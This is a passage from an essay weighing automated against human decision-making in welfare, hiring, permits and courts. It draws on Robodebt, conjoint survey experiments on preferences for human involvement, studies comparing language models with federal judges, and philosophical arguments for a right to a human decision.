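This equals the officials' 12% when *p* is two thirds. The agency should therefore automate only if it is more than two-thirds sure of the claim, assuming as before that every error does the same harm. This threshold rises with the error rate the system would have if the claim were false. If that rate were 40%, for example, the threshold would be 87.5%.

Public resistance can lower *p*. Suppose the agency is 80% sure that the machine is good. The machine's expected error rate is then 10.4%, so the agency plans to automate. Then a council of benefit recipients objects. If such councils object to 90% of bad machines and 45% of good ones, the objection halves the odds that this machine is good, from 4:1 to 2:1. The agency is now exactly two-thirds sure and has no reason to prefer either option. If councils were any better at telling bad machines from good ones,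 the agency should keep its officials.

The argument depends on that difference in how people react. If recipients object to every machine, their objection is no evidence about this one, and the agency should remain 80% sure. The complaints about Robodebt were strong evidence, much stronger than a general dislike of computers would have been, because people could point to the specific months in which they had not worked, and the tribunal kept agreeing with them.

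These failures also make public insistence on human decisions harder to interpret, because people may not believe that a machine makes fewer errors. After Robodebt, an Australian who rejects a system that the government calls more accurate may care about accuracy as much as a utilitarian does.

Defenders of automation can make the good reply that all this supports better testing, not human decisions as such. Suppose the agency is 80% sure that its system is more accurate than its officials, and can run a trial that reliably shows whether it is. The agency will then automate if the system is more accurate and keep the officials if it isn't, which lowers its expected error rate to 8.8%. On 100,000 claims, that means 1,600 fewer errors a year than automating without a trial and 3,200 fewer than not automating at all, leaving aside the cost of the trial. Amsterdam did roughly this when it tested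 its model, found that it was no improvement and dropped it.

The agency should also test the officials' error rate. If they too get 20% of claims wrong, the machine can't do worse than they do, and the agency should automate even if it has little trust in the seller.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme took much the same view. It recommended that departments make their algorithms available to independent experts, that affected people have a clear way to seek a review, and that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions. It also wanted agencies to consult frontline staff and advocacy groups before introducing new systems, which makes sense if those people know things the designers don't. It did not recommend that officials make every decision by hand.

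The reply is weaker where an agency controls the test and has reasons to ignore its result. Australia's scheme ran until late 2019 even though the country had lawyers, a tribunal and an ombudsman. Where nobody independent can check a system, resistance may be the best evidence available. Officials who can refuse to act on a machine's output may also expose errors, but so could regular audits of random cases. On this argument, human involvement is useful for catching mistakes, and an agency could do without it once something else caught them better.

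### Whose acceptance should count

Most people who answer a poll about welfare are not claiming it. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) examined whether this matters by comparing claimants with non-claimants in three online studies with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain.

The first two studies asked people whether they would prefer a public servant or an AI program to handle an application, on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The AI was usually faster but wrongly rejected more people. Respondents in a US sample chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity would accept, on average, a rise of 2.4 percentage points in wrongful rejections to get a decision a week sooner. British respondents, who were asked about Universal Credit, would accept a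 rise of 5 points.

Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to accept the AI, by about 6 points on the scale in both countries, a modest difference between groups that mostly leaned the same way. Non-claimants also overestimated claimants' willingness, by 6.4 points in the US study and 4.2 in the British one, even though the British participants could earn money for accurate guesses. British claimants predicted non-claimants' answers about correctly. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits before, or who knew current claimants, did not predict noticeably better than other non-claimants.

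Greater concern for accuracy doesn't seem to explain this, even though claimants suffer the errors. In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave slightly less weight to accuracy than non-claimants did, and only about half as much weight to speed. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants overlook. In the British study, telling people that claimants could appeal to a human made no significant difference, so the missing factor probably isn't just the chance of an appeal.

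The AI was not more accurate than the officials in any of these comparisons, so the studies can't show whether claimants would refuse a machine that made fewer mistakes. In the closest case, from the British study, the AI was exactly as fast and as accurate as a public servant, and people leaned slightly towards the human, with an average of 45.4 out of 100. Other survey experiments have measured what people would give up to keep a human in charge.

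If acceptance matters because it is evidence, claimants' views should usually count for more. Anyone who had moved between casual jobs and benefits could have told the Australian government what was wrong with averaging income. But claimants have less reason than taxpayers to object to a machine that overpays people, and the studies by Dong and colleagues asked only about wrongful rejections.

If acceptance matters as a preference, counting only claimants makes it harder to justify keeping the imaginary agency's officials, unless claimants dislike the machine far more than everyone else does. A gap of 6 points on a 100-point scale doesn't suggest that they do. With all five million adults counted, keeping the officials was justified if each adult's dislike was worth more than 1/1,250 of the harm of a wrong decision. If only claimants count, and each of the 100,000 claims comes from a different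 person, each claimant's dislike must be worth more than 1/25 of that harm, a threshold 50 times as high.

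## Survey experiments on how much accuracy people would give up for a human

Researchers can use a conjoint experiment to measure how much accuracy people would give up to have a human decide. Each respondent sees several pairs of systems, with each pair described in a table, and picks the system she prefers from each pair. A computer sets every feature of every system at random, so systems with a human decision-maker are, on average, no more accurate and no more likely to allow appeals than systems without one. If people still choose them more often, it must be because a human decides.

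Few studies of public attitudes to AI use experiments of this kind. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys, while 12.4% used survey experiments of any type.

### Job seekers and hiring software

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed each of 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems. The AI either decided alone, made suggestions to a human who decided, or screened out some applicants before a human chose among the rest. Each system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. A system could also offer an explanation, an opt-out (the chance to ask for a human evaluation from the start), an appeal to a human after a rejection, or an independent audit for bias.

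Respondents chose a system 32% of the time when AI decided alone and 60% of the time when AI only made suggestions. Taking both kinds of human involvement together, involving a human raised the chance that respondents chose a system by 27.2 percentage points. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points, and the difference between those two effects could easily be due to chance. An appeal added 15.6 points, an opt-out 12.9, an explanation 12.8 and a bias audit 6.8.

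These effects are large compared with the four-point gap in accuracy between the imaginary benefits agency's officials and its machine. Each percentage point of error changed the job seekers' choices by about 0.014, so four points would change them by 0.057, roughly a fifth of the effect of a human. If claimants chose as these job seekers did, and the two systems were otherwise alike, about seven in ten would pick the officials. Claimants would split about evenly only if the machine's error rate were about 20 points lower than the officials'. This projection is rough because the machine's error rate of 8% is just outside the range that the researchers tested, and because an agency can also err by paying too much.

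Wang and colleagues warn against reading the effects as rates of exchange, so the results do not show that a typical applicant would accept 20 more wrongful rejections per 100 qualified people to have a human involved. Suppose four sevenths of the job seekers had looked only at whether a human was involved and the rest only at the error rate, each choosing at random when the two systems tied on that feature. Both effects would then have been about 0.286, close to the real figures, although nobody would have traded accuracy for human involvement.

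Real applicants were probably less rigid than that. About 77% of them chose systems with a human more often than systems without one, and their choices varied only slightly more between people than they would have if everyone had shared the same preference. But each applicant made only eight choices, too few to tell us much about any individual.

### Whether people value an appeal only for catching mistakes

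Wang and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish between two reasons people might want an appeal. The first is that appeals catch errors. If that is the reason, people would have less need for appeals as machines made fewer errors, and a utilitarian could expect the demand for human involvement to fade. The second is that people value an appeal partly for itself, perhaps because it treats them as someone whose objections deserve a hearing.

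If an appeal reverses half of all wrongful rejections, it corrects 5 per 100 qualified applicants when the system wrongly rejects 10% of them, and 15 when it wrongly rejects 30%. Someone who cares only about errors should value the appeal three times as much in the second case. At 0.014 for each percentage point of error, the appeal's effect on choice should rise from about 0.07 to about 0.21.

The appeal's effect rose by 0.001, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.020 to 0.022. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any change of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible, and to conclude that a feature's effect held steady only if the whole interval lay within that bound. The opt-out and the bias audit also passed this test, but the appeal is the clearest case because it corrects errors most directly.

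Error correction alone also does not easily explain the size of the effect. With 10% wrongful rejections, an appeal still raised an option's chance of being chosen by 0.150. Even an appeal that reversed all of those rejections would remove only 10 points of error, which at the same rate would raise the chance by about 0.14. The job seekers thus gave the appeal at least as much weight as they would have given one guaranteed to correct every wrongful rejection, unless they put an especially high value on eliminating the last few errors.

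Wang and colleagues mention two ways people who care only about errors could still have produced the flat result. Applicants may doubt that appeals work in a system that makes many mistakes, or they may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. The first explanation requires something of a coincidence, because the result would be flat only if applicants believed that the share of mistakes reversed on appeal was a third as large at a 30% error rate as at 10%.

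Older research supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues cite work by Lind and others from 1990 in which people judged a procedure fairer if they could have their say, even when they spoke too late to change the decision. They also cite a 2018 study by Dietvorst and others, which found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even by amounts too small to improve them much.

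These findings are good evidence that people care about procedure for more than its results. They don't establish that procedure has value apart from people caring about it, so a utilitarian can accept them all. But they do rule out the easy reply that the public will stop asking for appeals once the machine is good enough.

### The exception for human involvement

The researchers could conclude that the effect of the appeal held steady across error rates, but not that the effect of human involvement did. Human involvement added 0.285 to a system's chance of being chosen when systems wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 0.289 at 20%, and 0.239 at 30%. The confidence interval for the overall change ran from −0.067 to −0.025, which goes beyond the test's bound of 0.05.

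They also don't conclude that people value a human less when errors are common. The effect hardly changed between error rates of 10% and 20%, and the later fall is not statistically significant in a model that measures changes in odds instead of percentage points. Still, people who wanted a human only to catch mistakes should have wanted one more as mistakes increased, and there is no sign of that. The effect may have fallen because an applicant who reads that a system with a human in charge wrongly rejects 30% of qualified people can infer that the human isn't catching many mistakes.

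A further comparison supports this. Respondents slightly preferred a human who decided after seeing AI's suggestions to one who saw only the applicants that AI had passed. Only the first would see the applications that AI recommended rejecting, so people concerned with errors should have preferred that option more strongly when the error rate was high, but respondents' preference barely changed.

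### How far hiring resembles a public decision

Job seekers who dislike one employer's system can apply to another employer. Wang and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for people without that option, such as benefit claimants, who can't apply to another state. Unlike qualified job applicants, eligible claimants are also usually legally entitled to what they apply for. That might make them care more about accuracy, or more about having a person answer for the decision, and the experiment can't show which.

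The choices were also hypothetical. The respondents came from an online panel and could not reject both systems. The appeals and opt-outs they were offered required no time or effort, while a real appeal takes time and may fail.

The researchers also asked whether an employer has the right to use AI in hiring decisions. On a five-point scale, agreement averaged 2.85, while respondents' intention to apply to such employers averaged 3.24. About 8% doubted the employer's right but meant to apply anyway, so the number of applications would not reveal their objection.

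### Visas, parking permits and police software

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, tested decisions that the state actually makes. In December 2019 they surveyed 2,143 people in the United Kingdom, who compared systems for granting work visas and then residents' parking permits. Some respondents were told that officials had little discretion over parking permits, and others that officials had wide discretion to judge an applicant's needs and caring responsibilities.

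The table compares the results with those for hiring. It gives the change in the chance that people chose a system.

| Decision | More human involvement | Higher accuracy | Possibility of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring (US) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Work visas (UK) | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Parking permits, little discretion (UK) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Parking permits, wide discretion (UK) | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

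In the hiring row, higher accuracy means 10% wrongful rejections instead of 30%. In the other rows, it means the algorithm gets 99% of decisions right instead of 80%. These improvements are nearly the same size, 20 and 19 percentage points, so the accuracy figures are roughly comparable. Cost mattered about as much as accuracy, or more. Raising the cost of a visa application from £10 to £1,000 reduced the chance that respondents chose an option by 0.20, and raising the cost of a parking permit from £10 to £100 reduced it by 0.18.

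Human involvement had far less effect than in the American experiment. When officials had wide discretion over parking permits, people slightly preferred that the official make a quarter of the decision, but giving officials a larger share did not clearly increase support. This counts against the view that the public wants humans because they can consider individual circumstances. Respondents may have feared favouritism, but the researchers did not ask about this.

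Horvath and colleagues' results agree with those of Wang and colleagues on two points. People cared about being able to appeal, even more than about how much of the decision an official made. There was also little evidence that they wanted more human involvement when the algorithm was less accurate.

German researchers found a stronger preference for results over procedure. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* reports two experiments, with more than 3,000 people in total, on software that predicts burglaries or skin cancer. Respondents could choose either of two versions of an algorithm or no algorithm. The versions differed in cost, in the share of burglaries or cancers they detected, in whether anyone outside the software company could inspect them, and in whether the people affected had a say in the design.

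Respondents would give up transparency to raise the detection rate by roughly 4 points when detection was poor, and by a little over 6 points when it was good. They preferred a secret algorithm that predicted 10% of burglaries to no algorithm at all. The researchers conclude that citizens would give up accountability for small gains in effectiveness.

Whether those gains are small depends on how they are measured. Predicting 9% of burglaries instead of 5% nearly doubles the number predicted, and detecting 91% of skin cancers instead of 85% cuts missed cases from 15 to 9 in every 100. The experiments also never offered a human decision-maker as an alternative. Their results concern transparency and consultation, and someone who cares little about either could still insist that a doctor make the diagnosis.

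### People who doubt the stated figures

In Bansak and Paulson's *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (2024), about 9,000 Americans each compared ten pairs of decision-makers, either for pretrial release or for bank loans. Some respondents saw two humans, some two algorithms and some one of each. For pretrial release, the humans were judges, and a table showed the rate of crime by defendants each decision-maker released by mistake and the percentages of white and of minority defendants wrongly held in jail.

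The crime rate had the strongest effect on choices, followed by wrongful jailing of minority defendants and then of white defendants. Respondents gave much less weight to whether the two groups were wrongfully jailed at equal rates, even though the survey had told them that a difference raised concerns about discrimination. They applied much the same standards to algorithms as to humans. On average, they preferred a human to an algorithm that performed equally well.

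In an extended abstract of the same study, Bansak and Paulson report that people who believed humans perform better in the real world drove that preference. A group of about the same size believed that algorithms perform better and tended to prefer them, though slightly less strongly. These beliefs should have made no difference if everyone had taken the figures in the table at face value, so the preference does not simply reflect valuing humans for their own sake.

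This also makes the American hiring results harder to interpret. Researchers can show respondents an error rate but can't make them believe it, so some of the 0.272 may reflect doubt that AI deciding alone would reject as few people as the table showed. Such doubt is understandable after Robodebt.

Beliefs about accuracy also affect what people call fair. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked participants to rate the fairness of different ways of deciding where to send police, which pupils a school admits and where refugees settle. Participants rated procedures fairest when a human drew on a machine's predictions but kept a large role, and least fair when a machine decided alone. Differences in perceived accuracy explained part of the gap. Participants seemed to care little whether a human did all the work or a machine did most of it, which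 suggests that a fairly small human role can satisfy many people.

Comparing AI with humans can also shift people's opinions in AI's favour. Florian Stoeckel and colleagues asked 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring, by AI and by human recruiters, and varied which came first. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports that people worried less about AI if they had first thought about human recruiters. The university's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that people worried more about human recruiters if they had first thought about AI.

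Poll respondents who are asked only about AI may therefore express more concern than those who are first reminded of human failings. Stoeckel warns that officials could exploit this by talking about human bias instead of showing that their own system is fair. However, the experiment measured fear of discrimination, and someone may think a machine is less biased than a recruiter but still want the recruiter to decide.

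### Why the results differ

Whether people want a human to decide may depend more on the kind of judgement a task needs than on the size of the stakes. In Britain, human involvement had a small effect for both visas and parking permits, although a visa matters more. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe a study by Araujo and others in which people rated algorithms as fairer than humans when the consequences were severe. They also describe a study by Nagtegaal in which public employees rated humans as fairer for complex tasks and algorithms as fairer for simple ones.

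Who answers also matters. The job seekers were judging systems that might one day assess them, while the British respondents were deciding how their government should treat foreign visa applicants. But many of the British respondents could have needed a parking permit themselves, and human involvement had no more effect on their answers about permits than on those about visas. People's views of the particular humans who would do the job may matter as well. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred traffic cameras to police officers after seeing a picture that suggested the force had few Black officers.

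The most convincing explanation for the different results is that every system in the permit experiment involved a person. Only the algorithm's share of the decision varied, and an administrator processed the application even when that share was 100%. The American job seekers could face a system in which AI decided alone. People may care a great deal about having a person involved but little about how much of the work that person does, which would produce a large effect in the hiring experiment and a small one in the permit experiment. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants seem to have felt much the same.

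The British survey also took place more than six years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot, so attitudes may have changed. A forced choice can make a mild preference look strong, because even a slight preference is enough to decide between otherwise similar systems. That may be why the British respondents in the study of welfare claimants, who answered on a sliding scale instead, only slightly preferred a public servant to an equally accurate AI.

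### Mistake, preference or right

People may want a human decision-maker because they are mistaken about accuracy, because they simply prefer one, or because they believe they have a right to one. Mistaken or at least disputed beliefs clearly play some part, since Bansak and Paulson found that people's choices followed their views of how humans and algorithms perform. An agency that published trustworthy error rates could therefore expect to change some minds, but not all. The job seekers wanted appeals just as much when they read that the system made few errors, and doubt about the stated rates can't easily explain why.

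If every respondent had regarded a human decision as a right that no gain in accuracy could override, they would have chosen AI deciding alone only when the other system also lacked a human. That would have been about 17% of the choices in which it appeared, but they chose it in 32%. Some respondents may well have refused it on principle, and the averages are consistent with quite a few doing so. A person can also choose AI for their own case and still believe that others have a right to refuse it. Because these experiments measure only what people would choose, they can't establish whether anyone has a right to a human decision.

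The data best fit a preference for a human decision-maker. On average, a small gain in accuracy doesn't outweigh that preference, but a large one may. The benefits agency's machine is only four points more accurate than its officials, so the American figures suggest that most people would choose the officials even if they knew the error rates. That would count as public insistence in the sense used here if the majority proved stable and claimants chose as job seekers do.

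A utilitarian who takes this preference seriously need not have officials decide every claim. If the effects of an opt-out and an appeal are additive, together they come to 0.285, about the same as the effect of having a human involved. Suppose the agency automates its decisions but lets claimants ask for an official, and one in five does. If their claims are no harder than the rest, the agency would make 8,800 errors a year before appeals, 800 more than with the machine alone and 3,200 fewer than with officials deciding everything.

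## AI judges that apply the law more consistently than human ones

In some experiments, language models have followed the law more faithfully than federal judges did. Someone who claims a right to a human judge therefore needs an argument that would hold even if the machine made no mistakes.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a survey of 112 US federal judges in which more than 60% reported using at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 30% used AI for legal research. These judges used AI to support their own decisions, while the experiments tested how well a model would decide the case itself.

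### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They randomly varied what an earlier decision implied about the case and whether the papers described a sympathetic or an unsympathetic defendant. Judges may properly consider the earlier decision, though it was a weak precedent, but the description of the defendant was legally irrelevant.

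The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges. But the rate at which they upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, law and policy, but not what the defendants were like.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but the defendant's character did not. Law students had behaved much the same way in an earlier run of the experiment. Posner and Saran then reworded their instructions to make the model decide more like the judges, but this did not work.

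### Which state's law governs a car accident

Their second experiment, in 2026, used a newer model, GPT-5, and a more mundane case. For *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2022), Klerman and Spamann had asked 61 federal judges to decide a claim for damages after a car accident. The accident happened in one state and the people involved lived in another, so the judge had to work out which state's law applied. The choice mattered because one state's law seemed to cap the damages.

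American courts answer this question in two ways. Under an older rule, judges apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Under a more modern standard, they apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which here pointed towards the state where the people lived. The researchers assigned judges to the rule or the standard by varying where the trial took place.

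GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, and the judges gave it 52% of the time. If the two states were the only serious candidates, random guessing would have done about as well as the judges. With only 61 judges in the sample, the true figure for federal judges could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 65%.

"Correct" here means the answer that the researchers think the legal doctrine requires. That answer is reasonably clear under the older rule, which only requires a judge to know where the accident happened, but less clear under the standard, which lets judges weigh several connections. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on the blog Conflict of Laws, Klerman and Spamann report that judges who were supposed to use the standard tended to decide by the older rule. Some may have mistakenly applied the wrong test. Others may have given extra weight to the place of the accident,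 which the standard arguably allows.

The judges also tended to err in the same direction. Klerman and Spamann reported in an early version of their paper that many awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require the cap. Unlike the war-crimes judges, these judges did not noticeably favor the more sympathetic party.

GPT-5's perfect score on one accident case does not show that it would apply the law perfectly in others. The problem may also have been in its training data, since versions of the study had been public since 2021. Still, these results do not support defending human judges on the ground that they know the law better.

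### Whether a good judge follows every rule

Posner himself does not want GPT-5 to serve as a judge. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which he noted that law students apply rules rigidly too, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He argued that experience and social context have always shaped judges' decisions, while their published opinions give only the "official story". Language models learn from that official story. The war-crimes appeal illustrates his point, because a model that learned from those judges' written reasons would treat the defendant's character as having played no part in their decisions.

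It is unclear whether the model lacks any wisdom that the judges have. The war-crimes judges treated two defendants differently for a reason that the law excludes and that none of them wrote down. Even if the reason was good, opposing lawyers never had a chance to answer it. The accident case supports Posner's view better. Many people would rather see an injured person fully compensated than see a cap enforced, although a judge who ignores a cap also overrules the lawmakers who set it.

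A utilitarian would say that the disagreement is about what judges should aim for. The machine did better in both experiments if the aim is legal correctness. But if the aim is the best result for everyone affected, we don't know whether the machine or the humans were more accurate, because neither experiment measured that.

Posner also objects that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, and that courts belong to a hierarchy of institutions that would be hard to reproduce artificially. He is most persuasive on close cases, where he would like a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it". When the law supports either answer equally well, neither is more correct, so a machine can't be more accurate than a human judge. People can reasonably care who makes the choice and whether they can hold that person to account.

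*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), a study led from Bar-Ilan University in Israel, tested more broadly whether models can depart from a rule. It compared three models with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the rule against the justice of the case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice.

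Suppose a careless company and a hospital patient both miss a filing deadline by a day. A human judge might enforce the deadline against the company and excuse the patient. A model told to follow the law would tend to enforce the deadline against both, and one told to do justice would tend to ignore it in both cases. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. They became somewhat less rigid when the researchers asked them to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would decide. The three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) were well behind the best models of late 2026, so newer ones may be better at distinguishing such cases.

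Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied far less than people's, but that consistency may not last from one year to the next. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* reports research by Carissa Chen, who put 100 questions about the meaning of legal words to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries, and found that the answers were inconsistent over time. These findings are compatible, because a model can treat all of today's litigants alike while its replacement treats next year's differently. A court could use the same version for years, but it would then keep that version's mistakes too.

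Consistency can also hide mistakes. When two judges answer the same question differently, the losing side has grounds for an appeal, and a higher court may have to settle the question. If one model gives every court the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement to reveal the mistake.

### Someone to bear the weight of a decision

Several writers think that even if engineers solved all these problems and built a machine that judged accurately by whatever standard the law sets, the person judged would still lack something she is owed.

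Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, bases her argument on the duties that come with certain roles, such as a judge's duties to a defendant or a doctor's to a patient. If a court sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for treatment that would save them, that person deserves a decision from somebody who appreciates what it means for their particular life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight, and she thinks recognition respect requires it. Recognition respect is the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for giving proper consideration, when deciding how to act, to the fact that someone is a person.

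On this view, a machine's decision can degrade someone even if every expert agrees that it was correct. This complaint differs from the common worry that nobody will answer for a machine's errors, because it can apply when the machine makes no error. Susienka adds that the people who hand over such decisions give up practice in taking responsibility for one another.

This is a plausible account of why a correct life sentence from a machine might still seem wrong, but it sets a high standard for human judges. A judge with a full day of bail hearings can't dwell on what jail would do to each defendant, so if she must actually appreciate the stakes, many human decisions already fall short. Requiring only that she be capable of appreciating them would do very little for the defendant.

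Respect for one person may also mean that another loses his freedom. Suppose a thoughtful judge wrongly jails a man whom the machine would rightly have released. He is still in jail, even though she bore the moral weight of the decision. His claim to a correct decision conflicts with the claim to a human one, and Susienka's argument doesn't show that his should lose. The argument fits grave decisions that go against someone. It has little force when the decision is favourable, because a claimant whose benefits are approved hardly needs anyone to have agonised over her case.

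### A judge who could be in the defendant's place

*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* lists Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson among writers with doubts about AI judges. Their objection is based on equality. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions about others should be open to having others make such decisions about them. A judge who sends a man to prison could one day be put on trial herself, but a machine can't go to prison, so it judges from outside the community of people who live under the law. The argument resembles the religious teaching that judges should remember they too may need mercy.

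The argument has the advantage of not depending on how well the machine performs. Its weakness is that judges are often unlikely ever to be in the position of the people they judge. A tenured federal judge will probably never apply for food aid, and a citizen who rules on asylum claims will never need to make one in her own country. The argument could require only that the exchange of roles be possible in principle, but that possibility may have no effect on how judges decide. If the exchange has to be a real prospect, the argument supports juries much better than it supports judges or welfare officers.

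Imagining oneself in the defendant's place can also lead to unfairness, because it is easier with some defendants than with others. In the war-crimes experiment, the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants had the same legal case. A judge's empathy may have helped the sympathetic defendant, but the other was just as liable to punishment and just as much a member of the human community.

A defender of automated decisions could instead look for this equality among lawmakers. If legislators must live under the same rules as everyone else, and a machine applies those rules to them too, citizens are still governing each other. That seems a fair answer for taxes or parking permits, but it is less convincing for punishment. When a community punishes someone, it condemns him as well as applying a rule to him, and it is hard to see how a machine could condemn someone on the community's behalf.

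### Reasons a person can use

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people have a right to know why institutions treat them as they do. One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to rate its teachers. The city fired some teachers partly because of their scores, and those teachers could find nobody who could explain the scores.

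Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do, and sets three conditions for one. It must protect a weighty and widespread interest from a real threat, it must protect that interest better than the alternatives would, and its cost must be tolerable, in the sense that nobody could reasonably reject it. The interest she has in mind is informed self-advocacy, which covers three abilities:

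1. People can tell decision-makers about their interests and values, for instance when an institution is writing its rules.
2. They can plan ahead so that they meet the rules, as someone does who trains for a licence.
3. They can get mistakes and unfair treatment put right afterwards.

People can't do any of this well without explanations. Vredenburgh thinks the interest is weighty when an institution has power over people who can't avoid it, as courts and benefits agencies do. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025) likewise bases rights to explanation in court on the value of being able to contest a decision.

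Vredenburgh's argument is strong, but it supports a right to reasons, not a right to a human decision-maker. She acknowledges this, since her argument applies equally to a baffling bureaucracy. The war-crimes judges gave reasons that left out what had apparently influenced them most, so a defendant who read those reasons would have learned how to argue about precedent but nothing about that influence.

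It may be easier to find out what influences an AI judge's decisions than a human judge's. Spamann and Klöhn needed 32 judges and random assignment to detect the effect of sympathy, because nobody can make a judge decide a case, forget it and decide it again with one fact changed. A lawyer could run a model on the same case many times, changing one fact at a time. The model's account of its reasoning may be unreliable, as Posner says, but the repeated runs would show which facts changed the result.

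A right to explanation would still rule out some machines. The bail model that beat New York's judges added up the results of many small decision trees, and a defendant couldn't follow that calculation as he could follow a flowchart. If nobody can explain the most accurate model well enough for people to contest its decisions, Vredenburgh's right would require a court to use a less accurate one.

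### A hearing in a robot court

The legal theorist Lon Fuller held that a court's judgment is distinctive because the people affected take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. On his view, a machine that can't respond to reasons can't hold a hearing. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) discuss this idea in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* and then test whether ordinary people share it.

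The researchers ran their first experiment in September 2020 with 1,710 Americans. Each participant read a story about a man named John Smith, who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter after a bank robbery. John always lost, but the researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether he had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to follow. In the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. The stories described both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent.

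On a seven-point scale, people rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. The gap was not significantly larger for the sentence than for the camera, although the sentence called for moral judgement and could cost John ten more years in prison. A second experiment in March 2021, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, gave these results:

| Change in procedure | Effect on fairness rating |
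|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a judge | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.29 |
| The reasoning is easy to follow | +0.30 |

A hearing raised the fairness rating about as much when an algorithm decided as when a judge did, so people did not regard talking to a machine as pointless. Chen and colleagues conclude that better procedure can offset the algorithm's disadvantage. The effects of a hearing and clear reasoning add up to almost exactly 0.58, the gap between judge and algorithm, so an algorithm with both should seem about as fair as a judge with neither.

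However, a judge who also held a hearing and gave reasons would still seem fairer than the algorithm by about as much as before. Adding these features to an algorithm can therefore offset its disadvantage only where the existing human procedure is poor. This could help a benefits agency whose officials decide from the file and send a form letter, but it would do much less for a criminal court that already hears defendants and gives reasons.

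The researchers estimate that 29% of the gap came from beliefs about accuracy, 27% from beliefs about how thoroughly the decision-maker considered the facts, 12% from doubts about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective, and only 2% from doubts about whether John had a chance to speak. If that is right, most of the gap could shrink as people come to trust the machine's accuracy. But the estimates depend on assumptions that nobody can check, and nearly 30% of the gap remains unexplained. Some of that remainder may come from people who think a human should judge.

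These participants were also reading about someone else losing a case, and people who had just lost their own might feel differently. More importantly, a hearing can seem fair without being fair. Participants had to accept the story's claim that the algorithm could judge John's credibility. If a real court let people speak but its algorithm ignored what they said, they might still rate the hearing as fairer, but the court would be deceiving them.

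A hearing is real if what the person says can change the result when it should. Models may meet that standard for only some pleas. GPT-4o responded to precedent, so a model might give a real hearing to a lawyer who has found a relevant case. What John says about whether there is a smudge on his lens might also change its decision. But John also asked for a lighter sentence because he hadn't meant anyone to die, and a plea like that may have little effect on a model that largely ignores justice when told to follow the law.

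### Huq's case for better machines

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, made the most thorough reply to arguments of this kind. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he argues that no general case for such a right succeeds, although Susienka cites him as an advocate of it. He considers only decisions that the state makes in large numbers and for which it has enough past data to make good predictions. These include welfare decisions and the predictions involved in bail and sentencing, but not most trials.

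He considers four possible grounds for the right: that humans are more accurate, that people have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, that machines don't reason or treat people as individuals, and that automation harms society more widely. *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay by law professor Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, sets out several of his replies.

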